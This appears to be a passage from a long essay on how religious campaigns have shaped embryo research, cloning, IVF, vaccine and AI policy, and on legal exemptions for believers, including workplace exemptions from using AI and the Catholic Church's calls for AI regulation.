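Vakili and colleagues also found that much of the research moved to places with more favorable policies. California produced 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells and Massachusetts 12%. After about 2007, publications rose in states that had funded the research early and fell in states that never did. Americans worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with scientists in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that Bush's policy had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and donors to pay. This may be true of California, where voters might not have approved $3 billion if Washington had been paying.

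National laws seem to have had a stronger effect. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as restrictive, including Germany, Italy and Japan, contributed 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells. Some of their scientists might have avoided embryo research even without these laws, but the gap is much larger than anything the study found in the United States.

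### Stem cells without embryos

In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues at Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and made some of them behave like embryonic stem cells. The following year, his group and a group at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human cells. These are called induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells because scientists have induced ordinary cells to become pluripotent, or able to turn into almost any type of cell. In 2012, Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

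Bush could fairly say that events had supported him. In his veto message, a month before the mouse paper appeared, he had expressed hope that scientists would find cells as versatile as embryonic ones without destroying embryos. Some opponents of embryo research declared the debate over.

The claim that American limits brought about the discovery is much weaker. Yamanaka worked in Japan, and he began with mouse cells, which Bush's rule did not cover. He did have moral reasons. He has said that he looked at an embryo through a friend's microscope, thought of his daughters and decided that scientists should find another way. But scientists would have wanted iPS cells even if nobody had objected to using embryos, because doctors could in principle make them from a patient's own skin and avoid rejection by the immune system. The limits may still have encouraged some laboratories to take up the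 new method quickly.

iPS cells also depended on the embryonic research they might replace. Yamanaka found the genes he used by studying which ones were active in mouse embryos, and Thomson, who had first isolated human embryonic stem cells, helped lead the Wisconsin work. Scientists then needed embryonic cells to check whether iPS cells behaved the same way. If every country had banned embryo research in the 1980s, iPS cells might have come later.

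Twenty years later, iPS cells have given the American government a new argument for limiting embryonic stem cell research. On January 23, 2026, NIH stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public where iPS cells and other methods could replace embryonic ones (NIH, 2026). Scientists could continue using the 503 lines it had already approved. NIH pointed out that demand had fallen and that it had last approved a line in December 2023. Louttit (2026) applauded the review in *Public Comment* on behalf of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group.

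The ISSCR, an international society of nearly 5,000 stem cell scientists and others, urged NIH to keep funding research on embryonic stem cells. These cells are still used in medicine, and the company Vertex makes its cell treatment for type 1 diabetes from them. The society also argued that since federal money already cannot pay for making new lines, further limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. This is probably too strong, because federal grants for studying new lines give private laboratories a reason to make them. But NIH had approved no line for two years, so few embryos are likely to be at stake.

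NIH also ended its funding of research with human fetal tissue in January 2026, which campaigners had sought for years. It cited alternatives such as organoids, small lumps of lab-grown tissue that imitate organs. Under earlier restrictions, a review board with many abortion opponents rejected almost every proposal it considered in 2020. The Biden administration lifted those restrictions in 2021. Scientific American reports that NIH justified the new cutoff partly by the small number of projects still using fetal tissue, although the earlier restrictions had helped reduce that number. According to *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, the military adopted a similar rule on October 20.

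American policy on embryonic and fetal research has changed with the party in the White House, except for the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress has renewed under presidents of both parties for 30 years.

### Italy's Law 40

In 2004 the Italian parliament put much of the Catholic position into law. Law 40 allowed fertility treatment only for infertile heterosexual couples. Doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer them all to the womb at once. The law banned donor eggs and sperm, almost all embryo freezing, and research that harmed embryos. Couples who carried a genetic disease could not have embryos tested for it.

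Catholic politicians in both the governing coalition and the opposition voted for the law. Some secular supporters wanted rules for a field that Italy had barely regulated. Newspapers had called the country the "Wild West" of fertility treatment after an Italian doctor helped a 62-year-old woman have a baby in 1994.

Opponents of the law collected enough signatures for a referendum, held in June 2005, on repealing its main restrictions. An Italian referendum of this kind is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so Cardinal Camillo Ruini, who led the bishops' conference, urged Catholics to stay at home instead of voting no.

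The law's supporters needed fewer people to win by abstaining than by voting. If 30% of voters never take part in referendums, winning by voting would have required more than half of the other 70%, or just over 35% of the electorate, while winning by abstaining would have required only 20%. About a quarter of voters took part. Between 77% and 89% of them voted for repeal, depending on the question, but the law stood because turnout was too low.

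The bishops may not have caused the low turnout in 2005. No Italian referendum had reached the threshold since 1995, and one on employment law in 2003 had a similar turnout without any campaign by the Church. Many people who stayed at home in 2005 were probably uninterested or found the questions too technical. The bishops understood the rules well and benefited from this apathy, so they did not have to persuade three-quarters of voters to abstain.

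Infertile couples then challenged the law in court. In 2009 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and the requirement to transfer all embryos at once, because they could endanger women's health. It ended the ban on donor eggs and sperm in 2014. In 2015 it let fertile couples with serious genetic diseases use treatment and embryo testing. Before these rulings, many Italians went to clinics in Spain, Switzerland and elsewhere, at considerable cost.

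The parts of the law that survived mostly affect people with less support in Italian politics, or affect research rather than patients. Single women and same-sex couples still cannot have fertility treatment in Italy. The ban on embryo research also remains. Of the papers Vakili and colleagues counted, Italian scientists contributed only 1% of those on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 4% of those on other stem cells. In 2024, Parliament strengthened the ban on surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else, so Italians who arrange it abroad now risk prosecution at home. The Church has had secular allies on surrogacy, which many feminists also oppose.

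### Why nobody has cloned a person

Reproductive cloning means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. A scientist would take the nucleus from one of that person's cells, put it into an egg without a nucleus, and place the resulting embryo in a woman's womb. Scientists in Scotland used this method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996. In research cloning, scientists make the embryo the same way but take stem cells from it instead of placing it in a womb.

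Many people expected a cloned baby soon after Dolly the sheep. In a 2024 essay on old issues of the technology magazine *WIRED*, Karpf recalls the physicist Richard Seed writing in 1998 that cloning was inevitable because someone else would do it if he didn't. In February 2001 *WIRED* predicted on its cover that a human would be cloned within 12 months. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid said that a cloned child had been born. Clonaid was linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth. It never produced any evidence for its claim, and no one has shown that a cloned person exists.

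Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The United States has no federal law against it, and the religious campaign is part of the reason. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, including for research, as Catholic and evangelical groups wanted. Supporters of medical research in the Senate would accept only a ban on cloning to make babies. The two sides would not accept each other's bills, so neither became law.

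In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others insisted that the treaty also cover research cloning. After years of deadlock, the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and continued to license research cloning. Religious campaigners got wording close to what they wanted, but they may have prevented a binding treaty against reproductive cloning.

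Religion only partly explains why countries banned reproductive cloning. Britain and Japan did so for largely secular reasons, including the welfare of the child and a belief that people should not manufacture copies of one another. Religious groups helped make cloning disreputable in the 1990s, but secular ethicists and most scientists also opposed it.

Safety was probably more important at first. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and many cloned animals die before birth or have serious defects. In 2002 the American National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a legal ban on cloning people because the procedure was dangerous and likely to fail. Animal cloning has since improved enough for companies to sell cloned horses and pets. But scientists in Shanghai used more than 60 surrogate mothers to clone two monkeys in 2018, and it would be irresponsible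 to attempt that with women.

Karpf emphasises money and careers. A secret cloning project would need a whole team willing to deceive their university and risk dismissal for an experiment that would probably fail. This is a good objection to stories about lone geniuses, but scientists sometimes break such rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Gene editing was cheap and already worked fairly well in embryos, while cloning primates was still very difficult. The taboo against cloning may have held partly because scientists have had no easy way to break it.

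Anders Sandberg's explanation, that few people want cloning, is also persuasive. Most people who want a baby can use ordinary fertility treatment, donor eggs or sperm, or adoption. Cloning would offer something extra only to a few, such as a person who has no eggs or sperm but wants a genetically related child, or parents who hope to replace a child who died. Safety concerns and weak demand seem to explain most of the restraint. If cloning became safe, researchers could see how much the moral objections were contributing.

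### IVF in the United States

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) involves fertilising eggs in a laboratory and placing an embryo in the womb. Clinics usually create more embryos than they transfer, then freeze or discard the rest. Anyone who thinks an embryo has the same right to life as a child has at least as much reason to object to this as to stem cell research. Marus cites an estimate of 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics in 2006, of which only about 100 had become "adopted" babies.

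In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were children under a state law that lets parents sue over a child's wrongful death. IVF patients, rather than a religious group, had brought the case, seeking compensation after somebody wandered into a storage room and dropped their embryos. But the judges relied partly on an amendment to the state constitution protecting unborn life, which anti-abortion campaigners had persuaded voters to approve in 2018. The chief justice, Tom Parker, also quoted the Bible and Christian theologians in a separate opinion.

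Several clinics stopped treatment because they feared lawsuits, and patients who were days from a procedure had to cancel. In less than three weeks, the legislature, one of the most conservative in the country, voted 81–12 in the House and 29–1 in the Senate to protect clinics from lawsuits and prosecution over damage to embryos. The governor signed the bill on March 6. The legislators avoided saying whether an embryo was a child, so the principle stayed in place but no longer had consequences for IVF.

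That June the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution asking its members to use only fertility treatments that respect the embryo, particularly in the number of embryos created, and to consider adopting frozen embryos. The Convention also called on the government to restrain practices that violate the embryo's dignity. The resolution did not condemn all IVF, probably because many delegates knew families with children conceived that way.

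In 2024 Republican senators blocked a Democratic bill to guarantee access to IVF, though most of them said they supported the treatment. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order asking for ways to make IVF cheaper, and in October he announced a deal with a drug company to cut the price of fertility drugs. Three months later his administration paused approval of new embryonic stem cell lines. Opponents of destroying embryos got a limit on research that uses a small number of them, while the government promoted IVF, even though fertility clinics discard many more.

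### When religious campaigns succeed

Four conditions seem to help a religious campaign limit a technology for everyone: the campaigners can ask the government to withhold funding, they have secular allies, few people already benefit from the technology, and those who want it have a substitute.

| Case | Main demand | Secular support | People already benefiting | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
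| American embryo research | No federal funding | Limited | Scientists, but no patients in the 1990s | State and private money, later iPS cells | Limits on funding since 1996, but research continued |
| Reproductive cloning | A legal ban | Very broad | Nobody | IVF, donors and adoption | No known cloned person |
| Fertility treatment in Italy | Legal limits | Some | Thousands of couples | Clinics abroad | Courts removed most limits on couples |
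| IVF in Alabama | Legal protection for embryos | Limited | Patients in treatment | Clinics in other states | Legislature protected clinics within three weeks |

Limits on public funding are the easiest restrictions for campaigners to win because they don't require anyone to stop doing anything. They appeal to people who have no firm view on embryos but think the government should not spend believers' taxes on what those believers regard as killing. They are also easier to defend in a legislature, since Congress can renew a budget rule each year without much debate, whereas supporters of a new ban have to win votes in both chambers. But a funding limit mainly affects people who cannot find other money.

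Whether campaigners win a ban probably depends most on how many people already benefit from the technology. American politicians have treated embryos in research very differently from embryos in fertility clinics, although the moral argument is almost the same. The clearest difference between the two cases is that voters have friends and relatives who used IVF or were born through it, while the people stem cell research might cure were mostly unidentified. In Italy, too, limits on fertility treatment for married couples were lifted while the limit on embryo research stayed.

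Timing also matters, because a ban meets more opposition once many families have used the treatment. The American government began refusing to fund research on human embryos in the 1970s, when IVF was still experimental. Doctors developed the treatment abroad and in private clinics that charged their patients. By 2024 more than 2% of American babies were born through IVF, and even legislators who believed that life began at conception would not let it stop. A ban in the 1970s would have faced opposition from far fewer families, although couples could still have gone to Britain, where the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

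Substitutes also help campaigners win. A politician can more easily vote against embryonic stem cell research if iPS cells might do the same job, and a scientist can more easily accept the decision. But if patients can go to a clinic in Spain, or researchers to a laboratory in California, a restriction only moves the practice elsewhere.

The cases are few and the conditions tend to occur together, so the cases can't show how much each condition contributes. Cloning was dangerous and had secular opponents, no existing patients and several substitutes. It is the strongest example of lasting restraint, but also the one where religious campaigners were least necessary.

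## Whether the law protects people who refuse

Believers who fail to change a law for everyone may still win an exemption from it. American judges and legislators have granted many such exemptions, but they have been much less willing to do so when an exemption would burden other people.

### A school, a payroll and a Sunday shift

Wisconsin once required all children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from Amish and related churches stopped sending their teenagers after eighth grade, and a local court fined them $5 each. They won in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Supreme Court found the high school curriculum "in sharp conflict" with Amish values, as the National Constitution Center puts it. The state could not show that one or two more years of school mattered enough to justify the conflict, since Amish teenagers were learning farm and household work at home.

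Under *Yoder*, a state needs a very strong reason to enforce even a generally valid law if doing so would seriously threaten parents' ability to raise their children in their faith. The judges expected few groups to qualify. They relied on three centuries of Amish history and said that someone who rejected modern society for personal and philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did, would have no claim.

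Ten years later, in *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against an Amish employer. Lee, a farmer and carpenter, employed several other Amish people but paid no social security tax for them, because the Amish believe they have a religious duty to look after their own elderly and needy. The government assessed him for more than $27,000. The Court accepted that paying would violate his faith, but reasoned that if he could refuse this tax, a pacifist could refuse the part of her income tax that paid for the military. An exemption would also have imposed Lee's religion on his employees. Under *Lee*, people who choose to go into business cannot use their own religious limits to escape laws that bind everyone else in that business, unless the legislature exempts them.

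Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people, as long as they gave up all Social Security benefits and their church supported its dependent members. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Lee should lose, but pointed out that extending the exemption would probably have saved the system money, because the Amish would not have claimed benefits. He thought the other justices' real concern was how many other people would ask for exemptions. In 1988 Congress gave Amish employers and their Amish employees much of what the court had refused Lee.

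The Supreme Court narrowed the constitutional protection in 1990, in a case about two men who lost their jobs after taking the drug peyote in a Native American ceremony. Since then, a neutral law that applies to everyone has usually needed only a rational purpose to be constitutional, even if it stops people from practising their religion. The Court kept *Yoder* as an exception for children's upbringing. Congress and many states have passed laws restoring some of the older protection against government rules.

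Employees have separate protection under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless this would cause "undue hardship". Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who would not work on Sundays, delivered mail for the US Postal Service. When it began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays, he moved to a rural station without Sunday deliveries, but they soon started there too. His managers disciplined him repeatedly, and he resigned.

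For decades, many judges had let employers refuse any religious accommodation that cost them more than a trifle. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. To refuse an accommodation, an employer must now show that it would bring "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Extra work for colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and colleagues' dislike of a religion never counts. The employer also has to consider alternatives, such as voluntary shift swaps. The court left the lower courts to decide whether Groff should have had his Sundays off.

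### When a small minority affects everyone

Lee's refusal would have cost other taxpayers little or nothing, but refusing a vaccine can endanger other people. The danger depends on how many people refuse and how closely they live together.

Epidemiologists use R0 for the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, each case infects R0 × (1 − *v*) people instead. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below one, which happens when

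*v* > 1 − 1/R0

For measles, R0 is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so the threshold is 92% to 94%. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine protect about 97% of people, so the share who get both doses has to be slightly higher than the threshold. Public health officials want vaccination rates above 95%, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026).

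The table applies the formula to MMR coverage among American kindergartners in 2025–26. The national figure comes from the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* page, updated in August 2026, and the state figures come from Axios.

| Place | Coverage | People each case would infect |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 98.9% | 0.5–0.7 |
| United States | 92.4% | 1.2–1.9 |
| Idaho | 75.2% | 3.2–4.9 |
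| A school with no vaccinated pupils | 0% | 12–18 |

These estimates are rough because they treat kindergartners as typical of everyone, assume that people mix at random and leave out immunity from past infections. But they show why a national average can mislead. A community whose children are mostly unvaccinated and attend the same school can have a large outbreak even if nearly everyone else in the state is immune.

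The share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.3% in 2023–24 to 3.6% in 2024–25, according to CBS News' *Vaccination rates among kindergarteners fall as exemptions rise to all-time high*. The CDC puts the figure for 2025–26 at 4.2%, or about 155,000 children. It was above 5% in 24 states, which would struggle to reach 95% coverage even if every other child had every vaccine.

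Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions* (2026), so the growth is in nonmedical exemptions. Not all of these are religious, because some states also accept personal or philosophical objections. Of the about 280,000 kindergartners without proof of full MMR vaccination, at least 125,000 had no exemption of any kind.

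The 2025 measles outbreak in West Texas began among Mennonites in Gaines County, where nearly one in five kindergartners had a vaccine exemption. Texas counted 762 cases before officials declared the outbreak over that August, and two unvaccinated children died. Mennonite teaching does not forbid vaccines, and Texas lets parents refuse them for any reason of conscience. The outbreak is therefore better evidence of the danger of unvaccinated people living close together than of the effects of religious doctrine.

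### The Amish schools of New York

From 1966 until 2019, New York allowed religious exemptions from school vaccination. The legislature repealed them after the worst American measles outbreak in more than 25 years, which was concentrated in New York. Legislators heard that health officials had traced 44 cases to one child with a religious exemption. Parents who still refuse can teach their children at home.

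State officials later audited three Amish schools and fined them a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools and several Amish parents sued, saying the fines could close the schools. Many Amish object to vaccines on religious grounds, and these parents would not accept homeschooling because they also believe that learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development.

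They lost, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court set the judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider. The Court had never done this to a ruling that upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, according to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. The reason was *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which parents had won the right to withdraw young children from lessons using storybooks that conflicted with their faith. That decision made *Yoder* a general rule that a government needs the strongest kind of justification for any policy that substantially interferes with a child's religious development, even if the policy applies to everyone.

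The Amish argued that compulsory vaccination was worse than the storybooks, because parents can answer a lesson at home but cannot undo an injection. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Miller v. McDonald* (June 2026). The judges said that the kind of burden matters, not its weight. A vaccination rule may burden parents heavily, but it does not teach a child anything or ask her to affirm a belief. Another federal appeals court had already reached the same conclusion in a West Virginia case.

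The parents also argued that a tiny, isolated group posed less risk than all the children in the state with medical exemptions. The judges replied that nearly all the pupils at these schools were unvaccinated, the situation that had most worried the legislature, and that diseases such as measles and whooping cough had recently spread in Amish communities. The threshold formula supports the judges, although an isolated school endangers its own pupils much more than other New Yorkers.

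By October 2026 the Amish case was back before the Supreme Court, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026). On December 3 the court refused an emergency request from James Childs, a Maine father whose son could not start eighth grade because he was not fully vaccinated. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that two of the nine justices, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled for him. The order is weak evidence of how the court would decide the Amish case, because Childs had asked only for temporary help and his lawsuit continues, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026).

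### The first exemptions from AI

People who object to AI have so far had more success with their employers than parents have had with vaccination laws. In May 2026 Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, obtained a religious exemption from using AI at work. Maus belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religion without a fixed creed, and had raised religious, environmental and ethical objections (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*).

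Maus's example inspired David Durman, a 45-year-old administrator at the University of Kentucky who edits grant applications and has been a humanist for about 30 years. Humanists base their ethics on human well-being and reason, without a god. Durman objected to generative AI but not to older tools such as autocorrect. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, that letting AI make decisions or work out what is true made him less able to act on his beliefs. He also cited AI's effects on jobs, the environment and creativity.

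The American Humanist Association helped him apply, and the university approved his request on September 25. He does not have to use AI himself to do his work. But he may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that rely on it. The university can review the arrangement as his job and the technology change.

The university had encouraged its staff to use AI but had not required Durman to do so. He applied because he expected a requirement later. The university therefore gave up very little, and his case is weak evidence of what would happen if an employer needed its staff to use AI. Maus's exemption is more informative because software employers are pushing AI hard. Osmonbekov notes that Amazon has urged its engineers to use AI and that the head of Shopify, an online shopping company, calls using it a baseline expectation.

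Neither request went to court, so other employers do not have to follow these decisions. Maus and Durman also acted as individuals. An Amish man who buys a car may lose his church, whereas Durman's exemption protects him while he refuses but gives him no reason to continue if he changes his mind.

### Why a humanist can qualify

Title VII protects more than belief in God. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, says that it covers sincerely held religious, ethical and moral beliefs, even if few people share them and no organisation teaches them. *A Win for the Human(ist)s* (Yona, 2026) traces this approach to a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had refused to declare a belief in God, as he was required to do to become a notary. The judges listed secular humanism among religions that do not teach belief in God. During the Vietnam War, the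 court also let men without a conventional faith refuse military service if their moral beliefs were as important to them as God is to a believer.

The EEOC does not protect personal preferences or purely political and economic views. An employee who dislikes chatbots, or thinks AI companies are too powerful, would not qualify for protection on that ground alone. This line can be hard to draw, because many people hold objections like Durman's about jobs and the environment for political reasons. His case seems to have differed because he could connect his refusal to long-standing beliefs about human reason.

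The same approach helps members of traditional religions whose leaders accept AI. Some Catholics may want to cite Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, but he has not told them to reject the technology. Michael Naughton, who directs a centre for Catholic studies, said that reading the pope's remarks as permission to refuse AI at work was "probably going down the wrong alley". Naughton may well be right about what the pope meant, but an employer has to consider what the individual employee sincerely believes, and the EEOC accepts that members of the same religion can hold different beliefs.

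### The argument for a general exemption

In *The Exemption Option*, published in Front Porch Republic, the historian Elizabeth Stice calls for religious exemptions from having to rely on AI in business, schools and government services. She argues that AI no longer seems optional, and that employers often require it because they fear being left behind, not because they have evidence that it helps. She suggests that objectors write a short statement of belief defining which uses they reject, since a movement with shared beliefs is more likely to win recognition than scattered individuals. She thinks exemptions would also benefit people who want to use AI, by showing that nobody has to adopt a technology automatically.

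In *A Jewish Case for AI work exemptions*, Rabbi Danya Ruttenberg (2026) sets out Jewish grounds on which an individual worker could ask not to use AI. She says that she is not arguing for a ban on all AI use, and that the larger problems need regulation.

The most ambitious proposal concerns government, which already uses algorithms to allocate welfare benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) draw on early modern Protestant ideas about lawful resistance to argue that individuals should have a constitutional right to refuse systems that impose moral assumptions while appearing neutral. A credible threat to someone's conscience would be enough to invoke this right, even before any actual harm. Under their proposal, local bodies such as tenant councils and tribal governments could also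 reject these systems.

Current law gives much less protection outside the workplace. Title VII does not cover a pupil or a person applying for benefits. A parent could use *Mahmoud* if a school required an AI tutor that taught moral views contrary to the family's faith, because the lessons would resemble the storybooks in that case. The parent would have a weaker case against a program that only taught multiplication. In government services, the main obstacle is a 1986 ruling against a Native American father who believed the government's use of a social security number would harm his daughter's spirit. The Supreme Court said he could not use his religion to dictate how officials kept their own records. By the same reasoning, a woman might win permission to fill in a paper form instead of talking to a chatbot, but she probably could not stop an official from running her form through an algorithm.

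### Sincerity, colleagues and ordinary software

Sincerity is hard to test. Judges will not decide whether a person has understood her religion correctly, so they can ask only whether she means what she says. The University of Kentucky held a meeting to discuss Durman's views. He had unusually good evidence of his sincerity, including three decades as a humanist and a habit of switching off AI features in his own software. The sincerity of someone whose religious objection to AI began last month would be harder to judge.

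New York's experience with vaccine exemptions suggests that some people will claim a religious exemption for nonreligious reasons. In the state's private and religious schools, the share of pupils with religious exemptions almost tripled, from 0.54% to 1.53%, shortly before the state repealed the exemption. Some parents may have had new religious convictions, but others probably disliked vaccines for different reasons and used the exemption because it was available.

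Congress found a good way to discourage insincere claims when it made self-employed Amish people give up their Social Security benefits in return for not paying the tax. Similarly, an employer could hold a worker who is exempt from using AI to the same standard as everyone else. This would deter people who only wanted an easier job, but it would be hard on sincere objectors if colleagues with AI worked much faster.

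That speed difference leads to the second objection, that colleagues will have to do the extra work. Suppose an editor with AI can finish ten grant applications a week and an editor without it can finish six. Colleagues would have to do the other four, or the employer would have to pay for more hours. A university with more than 30,000 employees could easily cover this, but a firm with 20 might be able to show substantial increased costs under *Groff*. A hospital would have an even stronger argument if a doctor refused a tool that caught dangerous errors, because the refusal would put patients at risk.

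The legal protection is therefore likely to weaken as AI improves. If AI saves an employee ten minutes a week, an exemption costs the employer almost nothing, so there is little reason to refuse it. If AI doubles what each person can do, the employer can more easily prove hardship. Exemptions may be easiest to get in the next few years, while many jobs can still be done without AI, and hardest to get once refusing AI requires a real sacrifice.

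The third objection is that AI may become inseparable from ordinary software. Microsoft says the University of Kentucky has made its AI tools available across campus. An employee can decline to open a chatbot, but she may not know whether AI ranked her search results, filtered her email or corrected her spelling. An exemption from "all AI" could soon mean an exemption from using a computer, which few employers could grant.

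Durman's arrangement is a partial answer, because it covers what he does himself and not everything the software does around him. An objector could make that distinction clearer by naming the tasks she will not hand over to AI, such as drafting an argument or judging an applicant. This would still work if every word processor contained AI, as long as she could ignore its suggestions. It would not help someone who believes any contact with AI is wrong.

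### A European comparison

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Like Title VII, it covers non-religious beliefs if they are serious and coherent enough. A government may restrict how people act on their beliefs only when this is necessary in a democratic society, for purposes such as protecting health or other people's rights. The Convention is worded more generously than the American constitutional rule since 1990, but judges at the European Court of Human Rights leave national governments a lot of discretion. In 2006 they rejected a claim by German Christian parents who wanted to teach their children at home, and in 2021 they let the Czech Republic fine a parent and exclude children from nursery schools over missing vaccinations.

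In workplace cases, the judges weigh the employee's belief against the employer's reasons. In 2013 they ruled for a British Airways employee who wanted to wear a cross, but against a nurse whose hospital considered her necklace a safety risk. The convention has no direct equivalent of Title VII's duty to accommodate, so a European in Durman's position would have to argue that being made to use AI disproportionately interfered with his beliefs.

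Under the European Union's data protection law, people can refuse to let a government office or company use a computer alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, although there are exceptions. They do not have to give a religious reason, so nobody has to test their sincerity. But the right covers only fully automated decisions, so it would not help an employee whose manager tells her to use a chatbot.

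## Whether religious bodies are refusing AI or asking for rules

Most large religious bodies that have taken a position on AI are asking for rules, not refusing the technology. The Haredi bans are the main exception. The workers who have obtained exemptions from using AI acted on their own, without instructions from a religious leader. Popes, bishops and denominational leaders generally expect their members to use AI and want governments and companies to limit what it does. Their success therefore depends mostly on governments and companies, over which they have no authority.

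### What the pope means by "disarming" AI

Two Vatican departments set out the Catholic Church's general view of AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note published in January 2025 under Pope Francis. They described AI as a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, because human thinking involves the body, relationships and a search for truth. They concluded that people should use AI as a tool, stay responsible for what it does and never pass a machine off as a person. They also repeated Francis's call for a ban on weapons that can kill without human control.

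His successor, Leo XIV, addressed the subject in an encyclical, which carries more authority than a departmental note. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the hardships of factory workers. The new encyclical is 42,000 words long, according to *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah's remarks at Pope Leo's event for encyclical* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

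The best-known demand of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is that AI be "disarmed". In a speech on May 25, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo said he had chosen a strong word to attract attention. He used it to mean freeing AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, and said that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. The encyclical states that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology, and in the speech Leo told his listeners not to fear it.

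Leo means disarmament almost literally when he talks about weapons. He also applies the word to algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare, jobs or security. Anyone could check whether a government had banned autonomous weapons, but people will disagree about when a hiring algorithm has stopped being an instrument of domination. The wider demand will need a lot of interpretation before a legislature can act on it.

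Leo was more specific that October, when he asked governments meeting in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He also wanted international institutions with shared standards and independent oversight, so that people could challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He opposed giving AI systems legal personhood because a person harmed by one might then have no human to hold responsible.

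His main advice to AI developers was to value a reliable system that serves people above an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This gives companies a reason not to build some systems at all, which goes further than asking them to use AI kindly. He also said that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI's applications and, "when necessary, reject" them, but he gave no general instruction to refuse AI.

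Leo asked believers to stay alert and to help build a fairer society. In May he told the biblical story of Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem, and recalled the 2017 floods in Peru, where he had been a missionary. These requests would require little sacrifice from most Catholics. In *Humanae Vitae*, by contrast, Paul VI asked married couples to change their private lives, and few did. Leo's requests are easier to support, but because they require so little, they are unlikely to produce a community with a lasting habit of refusal.

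Pope Leo's tone has also been more moderate than the word "disarmed" suggests. On a flight home from France in September, he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe, but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*).

### American churches

Catholic organisations in the United States have tried to turn the encyclical into policy. On June 2, 2026, the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about the encyclical's implications for AI law (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). By mid-September, the US bishops had formed an AI task force and were meeting technology executives and lawmakers (Christian, 2026, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*).

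Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley, chairs the US Catholic bishops' AI task force. In November he told the other bishops that it would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", speak up for workers and monitor AI's effect on jobs. Stanley (2026), in *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, adds that the bishops are especially worried about young people's use of AI. Cantú admitted in a video that bishops don't know much about technology, "but we're learning quickly".

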